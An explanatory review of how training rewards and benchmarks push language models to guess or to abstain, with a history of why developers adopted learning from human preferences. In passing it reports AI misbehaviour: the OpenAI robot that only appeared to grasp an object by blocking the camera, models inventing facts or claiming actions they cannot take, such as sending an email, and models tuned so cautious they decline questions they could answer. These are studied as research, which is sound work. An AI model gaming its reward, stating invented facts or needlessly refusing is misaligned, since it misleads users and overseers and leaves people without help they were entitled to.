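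Raters' instructions can instead push a model toward hedging, as the instruction to reward humility may have done with InstructGPT. But hedged answers can contain made-up claims too. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT said there was no clear answer, then claimed that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this failure to having too few training prompts with false premises.

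Their instructions for the final evaluation show that raters can tell useful doubt from vagueness when they know the facts. For example, a model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should reject the premise rather than reply that the matter isn't totally clear. A model that hedges on every answer, like one that always sounds certain, doesn't help users judge which answers to trust.

### Tests that reward guessing

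Human preference is only one source of pressure to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, argues that the benchmarks developers use to test their models are another. Most of the influential ones they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

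Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model knows 60 of the answers. If it abstains on the rest, it scores 60 and makes no mistakes. If it guesses and is right one time in ten, it scores 64 and gives 36 wrong answers. Developers who choose between model versions by score will keep the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues trace many false answers to the original training. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model has little basis for an answer if the fact appeared once or never in its training data. On this account, a chatbot can invent facts without learning to do so from demonstrations. Later training might correct the problem, but tests that give no credit for declining to answer encourage developers to leave it in place.

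The paper's proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, as in the earlier example of a reward for abstention. Because the question includes the penalty, the same model can abstain more often on tests where the penalty is higher.

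OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models alongside the paper. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks slightly higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training made the newer model more cautious.

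The argument applies to reinforcement learning as well as to tests. A reward that counts only right answers creates the same incentive to guess, and reinforcement learning trains the model directly to maximize that reward.

### When reinforcement learning removes "I don't know"

Gao and colleagues trained their two chat models on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions using GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same question. Another model judged whether each answer matched the known correct one. They compared several rewards with one another and with supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers.

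| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the prompt | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| SFT on correct answers | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0% | 30.1% | 69.9% | 0% |
| RL: right 1, all else 0 | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| RL: right 1, abstain 0, wrong −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
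| RL: *KARL*'s changing reward | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

When only right answers earned a reward, both models stopped abstaining altogether. Qwen's right answers rose by 14 percentage points, but its wrong answers rose by more than 18. Llama had rarely abstained before, and its wrong answers fell because it got many more questions right. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model answer more questions correctly while making it less likely to admit ignorance.

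Supervised training on correct answers also eliminated abstention, and it left both models with more wrong answers than this simple reward did. That supports the complaint against ordinary demonstrations, but it also shows that switching from SFT to reinforcement learning is not enough to preserve "I don't know". The reward has to give the phrase some value.

Experiments by Jha and colleagues show how much the reward for abstaining matters. They gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward r for abstaining. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when 2p − 1 is greater than r, so the break-even confidence is (1 + r)/2.

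| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Qwen3 4B: right | Qwen3 4B: wrong | Qwen3 4B: abstained | Granite 2B: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% | 100% |

The questions had four possible answers, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. When abstaining earned a reward of −0.5, it could never do better than guessing, and neither model abstained. Qwen had chosen "I don't know" on 7.3% of questions before this training, so reinforcement learning reduced abstention here too.

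At 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5%, when it couldn't abstain, to less than a third of that, but its right answers also fell from 67.5% to 48.0%. Granite, a smaller model from IBM, stopped answering altogether, which doesn't necessarily mean the optimisation failed. Granite originally got about 47% of the questions right. If it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, its confidence would never reach the 65% needed to make answering worthwhile, and abstaining every time would give the highest reward.

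Jha and colleagues tested the models on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The large changes are more reliable and follow the order that the break-even confidence predicts.

### Rewards that make a model too cautious

Gao and colleagues found that a fixed reward for abstaining could also lead a model to abstain before it had learned which questions it could answer. In the worst case, with small training batches, the model quickly began abstaining on every question. All its replies to a question then earned the same reward, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from and the model stopped learning.

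The abstention trap arises when a model's replies to a question include abstentions and wrong answers but no right ones. Suppose the model writes eight replies, six of them wrong and two "I don't know". If a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns 0, the average reward is −0.75, so abstaining is above average and becomes more likely. Such groups of replies were common early in training, and each pushed the model toward abstaining.

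The method in *KARL* changes the reward according to whether the model can currently answer the question. If at least one reply in the group sampled for a question is right, right answers get a reward of 1, and wrong answers and abstentions get −1. If none is right, abstentions get 1 and wrong answers get −1. In the first stage of training, half of the data uses a simpler reward for right answers only, so that the model explores before it learns to abstain.

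This definition of knowledge is generous. If the model gets a question right only one time in ten, a group of eight replies would include at least one right answer 57% of the time, and the reward would then penalize abstaining. *KARL* therefore sets a different boundary between answering and abstaining than a rule that requires 75% confidence.

Which reward works better depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, Llama trained with *KARL* scores 26 over 100 questions and the version trained with the fixed reward scores 23. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, *KARL* scores −7 and the fixed reward scores 0.4. *KARL* ranks first on the researchers' own measure of reliability, but a hospital might reasonably choose the fixed-reward model because it answers less often.

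Reinforcement learning also can't reward a phrase the model never uses. When Gao and colleagues used only the simple reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and the second stage couldn't reverse this. Jha and colleagues had the same difficulty with open-ended mathematics problems. Granite answered "I don't know" to almost none of them, and reinforcement learning alone did not change that. They first had to fine-tune it on data in which 30% of the answers, chosen at random, were "I don't know", and then apply reinforcement learning, which is the order Goldberg suggested. Afterward, Granite abstained on 39% of the problems. Its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and its right answers from 46% to 35%.

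### Abstaining on unfamiliar subjects

The evidence for reinforcement learning is stronger when the test questions differ from the training questions. After training on Google queries, *KARL*'s Llama answered 9.5% of questions wrong on a biomedical test, down from 43.9%, and 57.7% right, up from 55.8%. On TriviaQA, its wrong answers fell from 27.1% to 8.6%, but its right answers also fell by nearly four percentage points.

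An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, rewarded a model for correctly indicating how consistent its answers were. For each question, the model wrote ten answers and marked each one "sure" or "unsure". A second model then grouped the answers by meaning. An answer earned a reward if it was marked "sure" and its group had at least five answers, or if it was marked "unsure" and its group was smaller. The researchers counted "unsure" as abstaining.

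A model can give the same wrong answer ten times, so agreement among its answers doesn't show that they are correct. Because agreement earns a reward, the model could even learn to repeat its mistakes. An and Xu therefore added a separate reward for matching the correct answer.

One experiment compared reinforcement learning with the supervised method from *R-Tuning*, training models on one dataset of factual questions and testing them on others. The supervised method did better on the dataset used for training, by a measure that combines keeping right answers with abstaining on questions the model originally got wrong. It did worse on the other datasets because it made the models far too cautious. Qwen2.5 7B answered 51.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly before either kind of training, 15.1% after supervised training and 51.3% after reinforcement learning.

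Both *KARL* and An and Xu's paper promote a new method and may have tuned the supervised alternative less carefully. Still, both report that labels fixed before training can make a model abstain too often on unfamiliar questions. This strengthens the case for scoring a model's own answers, which was fairly weak after the experiments on short factual questions in the original training domain.

### Rankings made with an answer key

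None of these experiments used human rankings to teach abstention. The rewards came from known answers, supplemented in An and Xu's method by the consistency of the model's own answers. A program that has the correct answer catches nearly every mistake on a short question, and the developer can set the penalty for each mistake. Raters comparing two answers may have neither advantage. The results therefore support reinforcement learning with a reliable score but don't show that RLHF teaches a chatbot when to say "I don't know".

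A ranking can in principle contain the same information. Someone who knows that a model's guess is wrong can rank "I don't know" above it, and if the model usually gets the answer right, they can rank the right answer above "I don't know". Gao and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind. It samples a model's answers before training, uses their consistency to build ranked pairs, and trains the model on those pairs with DPO. On Natural Questions, it reduced Llama's wrong answers from 55.3% to 40.6% and Qwen's from 44.5% to 31.9%.

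The same training did not generalize well to TriviaQA, where it cut Qwen's abstentions from 17.0% to 1.7% and raised its wrong answers from 33.3% to 56.6%. The preference pairs were fixed before training began, so none could be added to correct the model when it started to answer too readily.

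## Why laboratories adopted preference learning

When Goldberg published his essay in April 2023, OpenAI researchers had been training models on human comparisons for almost six years. An argument first made in 2023 may explain why the method works, but it can't be the reason OpenAI chose it. The best evidence of the developers' reasons is what they wrote between 2017 and 2022, although the reasons they gave in papers may not have influenced the company's decisions.

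### Tasks that nobody could specify or demonstrate

Researchers had experimented with learning from human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, mostly on simpler problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to deep neural networks trained to control simulated robots and play Atari games. They pointed out that reinforcement learning needs a reward, but nobody knows how to write one for many tasks, such as getting a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer could devise a simple formula that roughly captures the task, but the robot might then satisfy the formula without doing what the programmer wanted. The researchers connected this problem to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values.

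Researchers mainly wanted to replace handwritten rewards. They also considered demonstrations, which a machine can either copy or use to infer a reward. But demonstrations require a person who can perform the task, and people can't easily show a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body how to move.

Christiano and colleagues showed a person two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A reward model learned from the choices while reinforcement learning trained the robot or game player. They wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. It also had to work on large problems, with teachers who weren't experts, and use little human time. Reinforcement learning could take thousands of hours of practice, and scoring all of it by hand would have taken people far too long. With a reward model, they judged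 less than 1% of it. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and the experiments with human feedback took between half an hour and five hours of their time.

DeepMind (2017), whose researchers collaborated on the work, also emphasised that non-experts could teach the system and that it needed little feedback. OpenAI's blog post on the same research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), opens by describing the removal of handwritten goals as a step towards safe AI. In the main example, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers then spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand and got a less elegant flip. OpenAI also reported a failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding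 it.

Only some of these reasons apply to chatbots. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so that reason still holds. But most people can write an answer to a question, so the claim that people can't demonstrate the task is much weaker for text than for a robot's backflip. Developers of language models therefore needed further reasons to prefer rankings to demonstrations.

### The case against copying human text

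In 2019 OpenAI researchers applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* focused on tasks for which example answers were missing or insufficient and automatic scores were poor substitutes for the real goal. Two of the tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful style and to continue one with vivid description. The model learned from 5,000 human choices, in each of which a person picked the best of four continuations. Raters then preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. They also preferred its cheerful text 77% of the time to that of a model trained to get high scores from a program built to rate product reviews.

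The researchers gave two kinds of reasons, which they labelled capability and safety. On capability, they argued that supervised training cannot correct the mistakes a model makes when it continues its own text. They expected this to matter most in dialogue, because a long conversation can take a model far from its training data. The goal of a dialogue is also hard to define without the person taking part. On safety, they thought that people would need language to supervise more advanced systems, for instance by judging a debate between two models.

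Truthfulness was already one of the researchers' concerns, and they checked the accuracy of 30 summaries from each model for each type of text. On Reddit posts, 26 of the preference-trained model's summaries were accurate, compared with 8 of the supervised model's. On news articles, the figures were 29 and 19. But the preference-trained model achieved this largely by copying whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. They suspected that some raters checked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

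A year later Stiennon and colleagues made a fuller case against imitation. They argued that the training loss does not distinguish inventing a fact from choosing a different synonym, and that it leads a model to copy poor demonstrations along with good ones. They repeated the concern about a model drifting when it continues its own text, and expected this to be most serious in long answers. They also noted that always choosing likely words can improve the text but can make it repetitive.

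They also described a longer-term motive. A false statement in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but mistakes by more capable systems may be subtle and dangerous. They thought that a car trained to imitate human drivers might be substantially less safe than one trained to drive as people would prefer.

### From instructions to ChatGPT

In 2021 Askell and colleagues at Anthropic described the goal as an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. They regarded imitation as the simplest technique to try after prompting, and thought preferences were promising because a model learns from them what not to do as well as what to do. Because human feedback was complex and potentially costly, they wanted to reserve it for goals that developers couldn't reach more easily another way.

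Ouyang and colleagues adopted the same three aims for InstructGPT in 2022. They started from the mismatch between predicting web text and following a user's instructions. That mismatch explains why a base model needs further training, but not why the training should include rankings, because demonstrations also teach a model to follow instructions.

The first InstructGPT models that customers could try had learned only from demonstrations, so OpenAI could offer an instruction-following model without preference rankings. It added training on rankings afterwards. Ouyang and colleagues used prompts that customers had typed into the first models to train the later ones.

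ChatGPT followed on November 30, 2022. That day, MIT Technology Review (2022) described a demonstration by Schulman, who asked it about diffusion models, a kind of image generator. The chatbot first misunderstood the question and then gave a wrong answer about DALL-E, OpenAI's own image generator. It got the answer right only on the fourth try, after Schulman told it what he had read. A user who didn't know the answer could not have corrected it this way.

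OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. And supervised training misled the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, not what the human demonstrator knows.

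### Which of Goldberg's arguments came first

The last of those reasons is the argument from ignorance, so OpenAI published that argument about five months before Goldberg did. Leo Gao had made it the year before OpenAI did, and Askell and colleagues came close to making it the same year as Gao. They wrote that an assistant must be honest about its own knowledge, and that imitating "a seemingly humble and honest expert" is not enough. One of their examples was an assistant that implies it can book a flight because the people it imitates can.

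These writers used the argument somewhat differently from Goldberg. Gao saw problems with reinforcement learning too, and Askell and colleagues used the flight example to show the limits of prompting. The ChatGPT announcement used the argument to explain why a model already trained with reinforcement learning still gave false answers. The claim that ignorance is the core reason to use reinforcement learning appears only in spring 2023, in Schulman's talk and Goldberg's essay.

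The argument from diversity goes back to Stiennon and colleagues' complaint about synonyms, but that complaint supports only tolerance of alternatives. They did not expect preference training to make a model's answers more varied, and they treated loss of variety as a danger. Their KL penalty was partly meant to stop the model from collapsing to a single kind of answer, and the penalty had a similar role in the 2019 paper.

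Askell and colleagues make the argument for negative feedback briefly, in their remark about learning what not to do. The learning-theory version, which involves a careless or hostile teacher, does not appear in any of the developers' papers described above. The oldest of the reasons is that people can judge what they cannot demonstrate. Making use of this was among Christiano and colleagues' aims in 2017.

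### Schulman's recollections

Schulman, who took part in the work, told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that the method OpenAI used for ChatGPT goes back to the 2017 paper and to OpenAI's safety team. He said the team aimed to get models to listen to people and do what people want. He saw the potential of the research and decided to "jump on the bandwagon" at about the time OpenAI finished training GPT-3.

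Schulman gave a more practical account on the podcast TalkRL, where he said that GPT-3 had impressed him and that he then saw making language models useful as the next frontier. A model that only imitates its training text isn't trained to do what the user wants, so developers could improve it a great deal by giving it the right objective. Schulman describes InstructGPT as the model that people could try on OpenAI's website, so he apparently gave the interview before ChatGPT came out. That makes it particularly useful as evidence, because ChatGPT's success couldn't have affected his memory.

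John Schulman later described the path to ChatGPT in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He said that base models needed elaborate prompts, and that people at OpenAI were working to make them easier to use. The company's main reinforcement learning effort went into models that followed instructions, because it was putting those into production.

### Five accounts of the adoption

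Each of the usual explanations makes a prediction that the documents can partly test.

| Account | What it predicts | Documents that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research found a product | Safety researchers had the method before anybody had a chatbot to sell | Christiano and colleagues; the interview with Manke |
| People preferred the results | Developers kept the extra stage because it won comparisons against SFT | Stiennon and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues |
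| Rankings make better use of labour | Developers weighed the cost of judging against the cost of writing | *Llama 2*; in part, Christiano and colleagues |
| Rankings make models truthful | Developers named false statements as a reason and designed the rankings to reduce them | In part, Ouyang and colleagues and TalkRL |
| Others copied ChatGPT | Other laboratories began after November 2022 | The timing of *Llama 2* |

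Good evidence supports the safety account of the method's origin. Paul Christiano co-wrote OpenAI's papers of 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2022. Jan Leike worked on the first of these at DeepMind and later co-led InstructGPT, a project of OpenAI's Alignment team. But safety wasn't the only motive even at the start, since the 2017 paper also aimed to extend reinforcement learning to more tasks. Other researchers were working on similar methods. In 2019, at the same time as OpenAI, Böhm and colleagues trained a summarising model on a reward learned from human ratings. Someone else might well have developed RLHF for chatbots if OpenAI's safety team hadn't, though perhaps later.

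Safety also explains less about why OpenAI later invested in the method. Schulman told Patel that the work received its resources because it improved models the company was selling. Better ratings are the simplest explanation for that decision. Ouyang and colleagues measured success mainly by raters' preferences, and by that measure the second stage clearly improved on demonstrations.

Despite the good ratings, OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular. Schulman told Manke that 30 or 40 friends and relatives of staff had tried the chatbot before its release, and they liked it but nobody raved about it. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, a stronger model, so few people there were excited about ChatGPT. Schulman attributes its popularity mainly to ease of use, and the chat format may have contributed to that as much as the rankings did. He told Patel that "complete this text, but in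 a nice or helpful way" had been a confusing task for both the model and the people who labelled its data, whereas people had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave.

The labour account is harder to support from OpenAI's early papers. The savings in 2017 came from not needing a person to score thousands of hours of practice or a programmer to write a reward, rather than from avoiding demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues spent far more on comparisons than on demonstrations, which were free. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank several answers at once to speed up the work, which shows that they cared about cost but not that they chose rankings to reduce it.

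Schulman said that raters for WebGPT, a model that answered questions with the help of a web browser, might spend half an hour comparing two answers, yet the training used only their final choice. His team also collected ratings of coherence and factual accuracy, but these gave little further improvement. He told TalkRL that the method seemed "kind of dumb" but was hard to beat. Among the developers, Meta made the clearest case that rankings were a better use of labour, in its 2023 paper *Llama 2*.

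Goldberg names truthfulness as part of OpenAI's motive, and some evidence supports this. Schulman confirmed to TalkRL that it was one of the criteria for InstructGPT, and GPT-3's unreliability with facts was one reason for the WebGPT project. But this evidence doesn't show that OpenAI chose rankings to make its models truthful. InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness first when they produced the training data. For WebGPT, the researchers gave raters citations to check because many questions were on subjects the raters knew nothing about.

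Schulman's account to Patel also suggests that rankings were not the decisive factor. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI released another model trained with reinforcement learning, which wrote well but was worse at facts and at recognising its own limits. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. The developers corrected this with a small number of examples, about 30 as he remembered it, in which the model explained that it couldn't do such things. The model generalised this to abilities that the examples did not mention. Schulman does not say at which stage of training they used the examples, but this kind of honesty evidently depended more on the right data than on a large number of rankings.

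At least two other laboratories, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not simply copy ChatGPT, because they were working on preference learning before its release. DeepMind had worked on the method since 2017. Its Sparrow project, which Schulman mentioned in the TalkRL interview, trained reward models for separate rules. Anthropic published its comparison of preferences and imitation in 2021. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had worked on OpenAI's papers of 2017 and 2019, co-wrote it, so the method seems to have spread partly because people who knew it changed employers.

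Copying is a more plausible explanation for companies that started later. Meta compared its Llama 2 models with ChatGPT, and many of its researchers had at first favoured demonstrations. ChatGPT's success may have persuaded them to try rankings, but this is a guess, because Meta's paper doesn't report the discussions that led to the project. Their own results, which the paper does report, persuaded them to continue.

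Too little is public about the leading commercial models to choose between these accounts. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT with a blog post rather than a research paper. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* confirms that GPT-4 went through RLHF but gives no details of the dataset or the training method. To decide whether ratings, cost or truthfulness mattered most, researchers would need internal budgets, or experiments in which a company trained a model without the rankings and checked what got worse.

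### Whether ChatGPT needed reinforcement learning

Patel asked Schulman whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which did not offer reinforcement learning. Schulman thought somebody with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close, but not with a single round of training on human-written answers. He said models have difficulty reproducing such answers exactly, even very good ones. Without reinforcement learning, he thought, a developer would probably have gone through several rounds in which people edited the model's answers and the model trained on the edited versions.

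This procedure uses the model's own answers and human corrections, but no rankings. It resembles the method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed for imitation learning in 2011. Schulman called it "a bit more like RL", which fits Goldberg's broad definition of RL. If Schulman is right, the indispensable part of ChatGPT's training was repeated feedback on the model's own writing, and rankings were one practical way to provide it. He was giving an opinion and did not describe anyone running the experiment, although few people were in a better position to judge.

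### What survives in current recipes

Published recipes still train on demonstrations first and preferences second, as InstructGPT's did, but other models now do much of the work that contractors once did. Olmo 3 is a well-documented example. Two other models generated all the demonstrations for its Think models, about 180 times as many as InstructGPT was trained on.

Demonstrations are now so plentiful that the objections that people write them too slowly and carelessly are much weaker for developers who can use another model's answers. Schulman expected something like this. He told Patel that models' output was arguably better than most of the web, which was a reason to use more computing power on training after the base model.

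Schulman warned that a small model trained to copy a better-informed chatbot can learn to state things it doesn't know. The problem matters more now that this training uses millions of demonstrations, because nobody can check that many by hand against what the model knows.

Olmo 3's next stage is DPO, with another model supplying some of the judgements. This removes much of the cost of human raters, so saving people's time becomes a weaker reason to use rankings. The claim that judging is easier than writing is unaffected, and may be as true of models as of people. But using a model as a judge changes the purpose of the method, which Christiano and colleagues intended as a way to tell a machine what people want when nobody could write it down. A model can do this in people's place only as well as it has learned their preferences, and the model trained on its judgements may also learn its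 mistakes.

DPO still trains a model on what not to do, as Askell and colleagues wanted, but its fixed set of pairs can't respond to the model's new mistakes. In Olmo 3, the last stage can, because it uses reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. This is relevant to the concern in the 2019 and 2020 papers that a model may go wrong when it continues its own text, since long chains of reasoning give it more chances to do so. The last stage also provides the source of truth that OpenAI said was missing when it trained ChatGPT, but only for questions whose answers a program can check.

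For those questions, developers no longer need a ranking to find out which answer is correct. They can write down the reward, which Christiano and colleagues regarded as the easy case. But this brings back an old risk, because a program may pass every test and still not do what the user needed.

Human or machine preferences remain most useful where no test can determine whether an answer is good. Nobody has a formula for the best version of a story or a letter of condolence. Christiano and colleagues argued in 2017 that people can judge a robot's backflip even though few could demonstrate one. Their reasoning still applies to writing, although many people can write a fair letter themselves.
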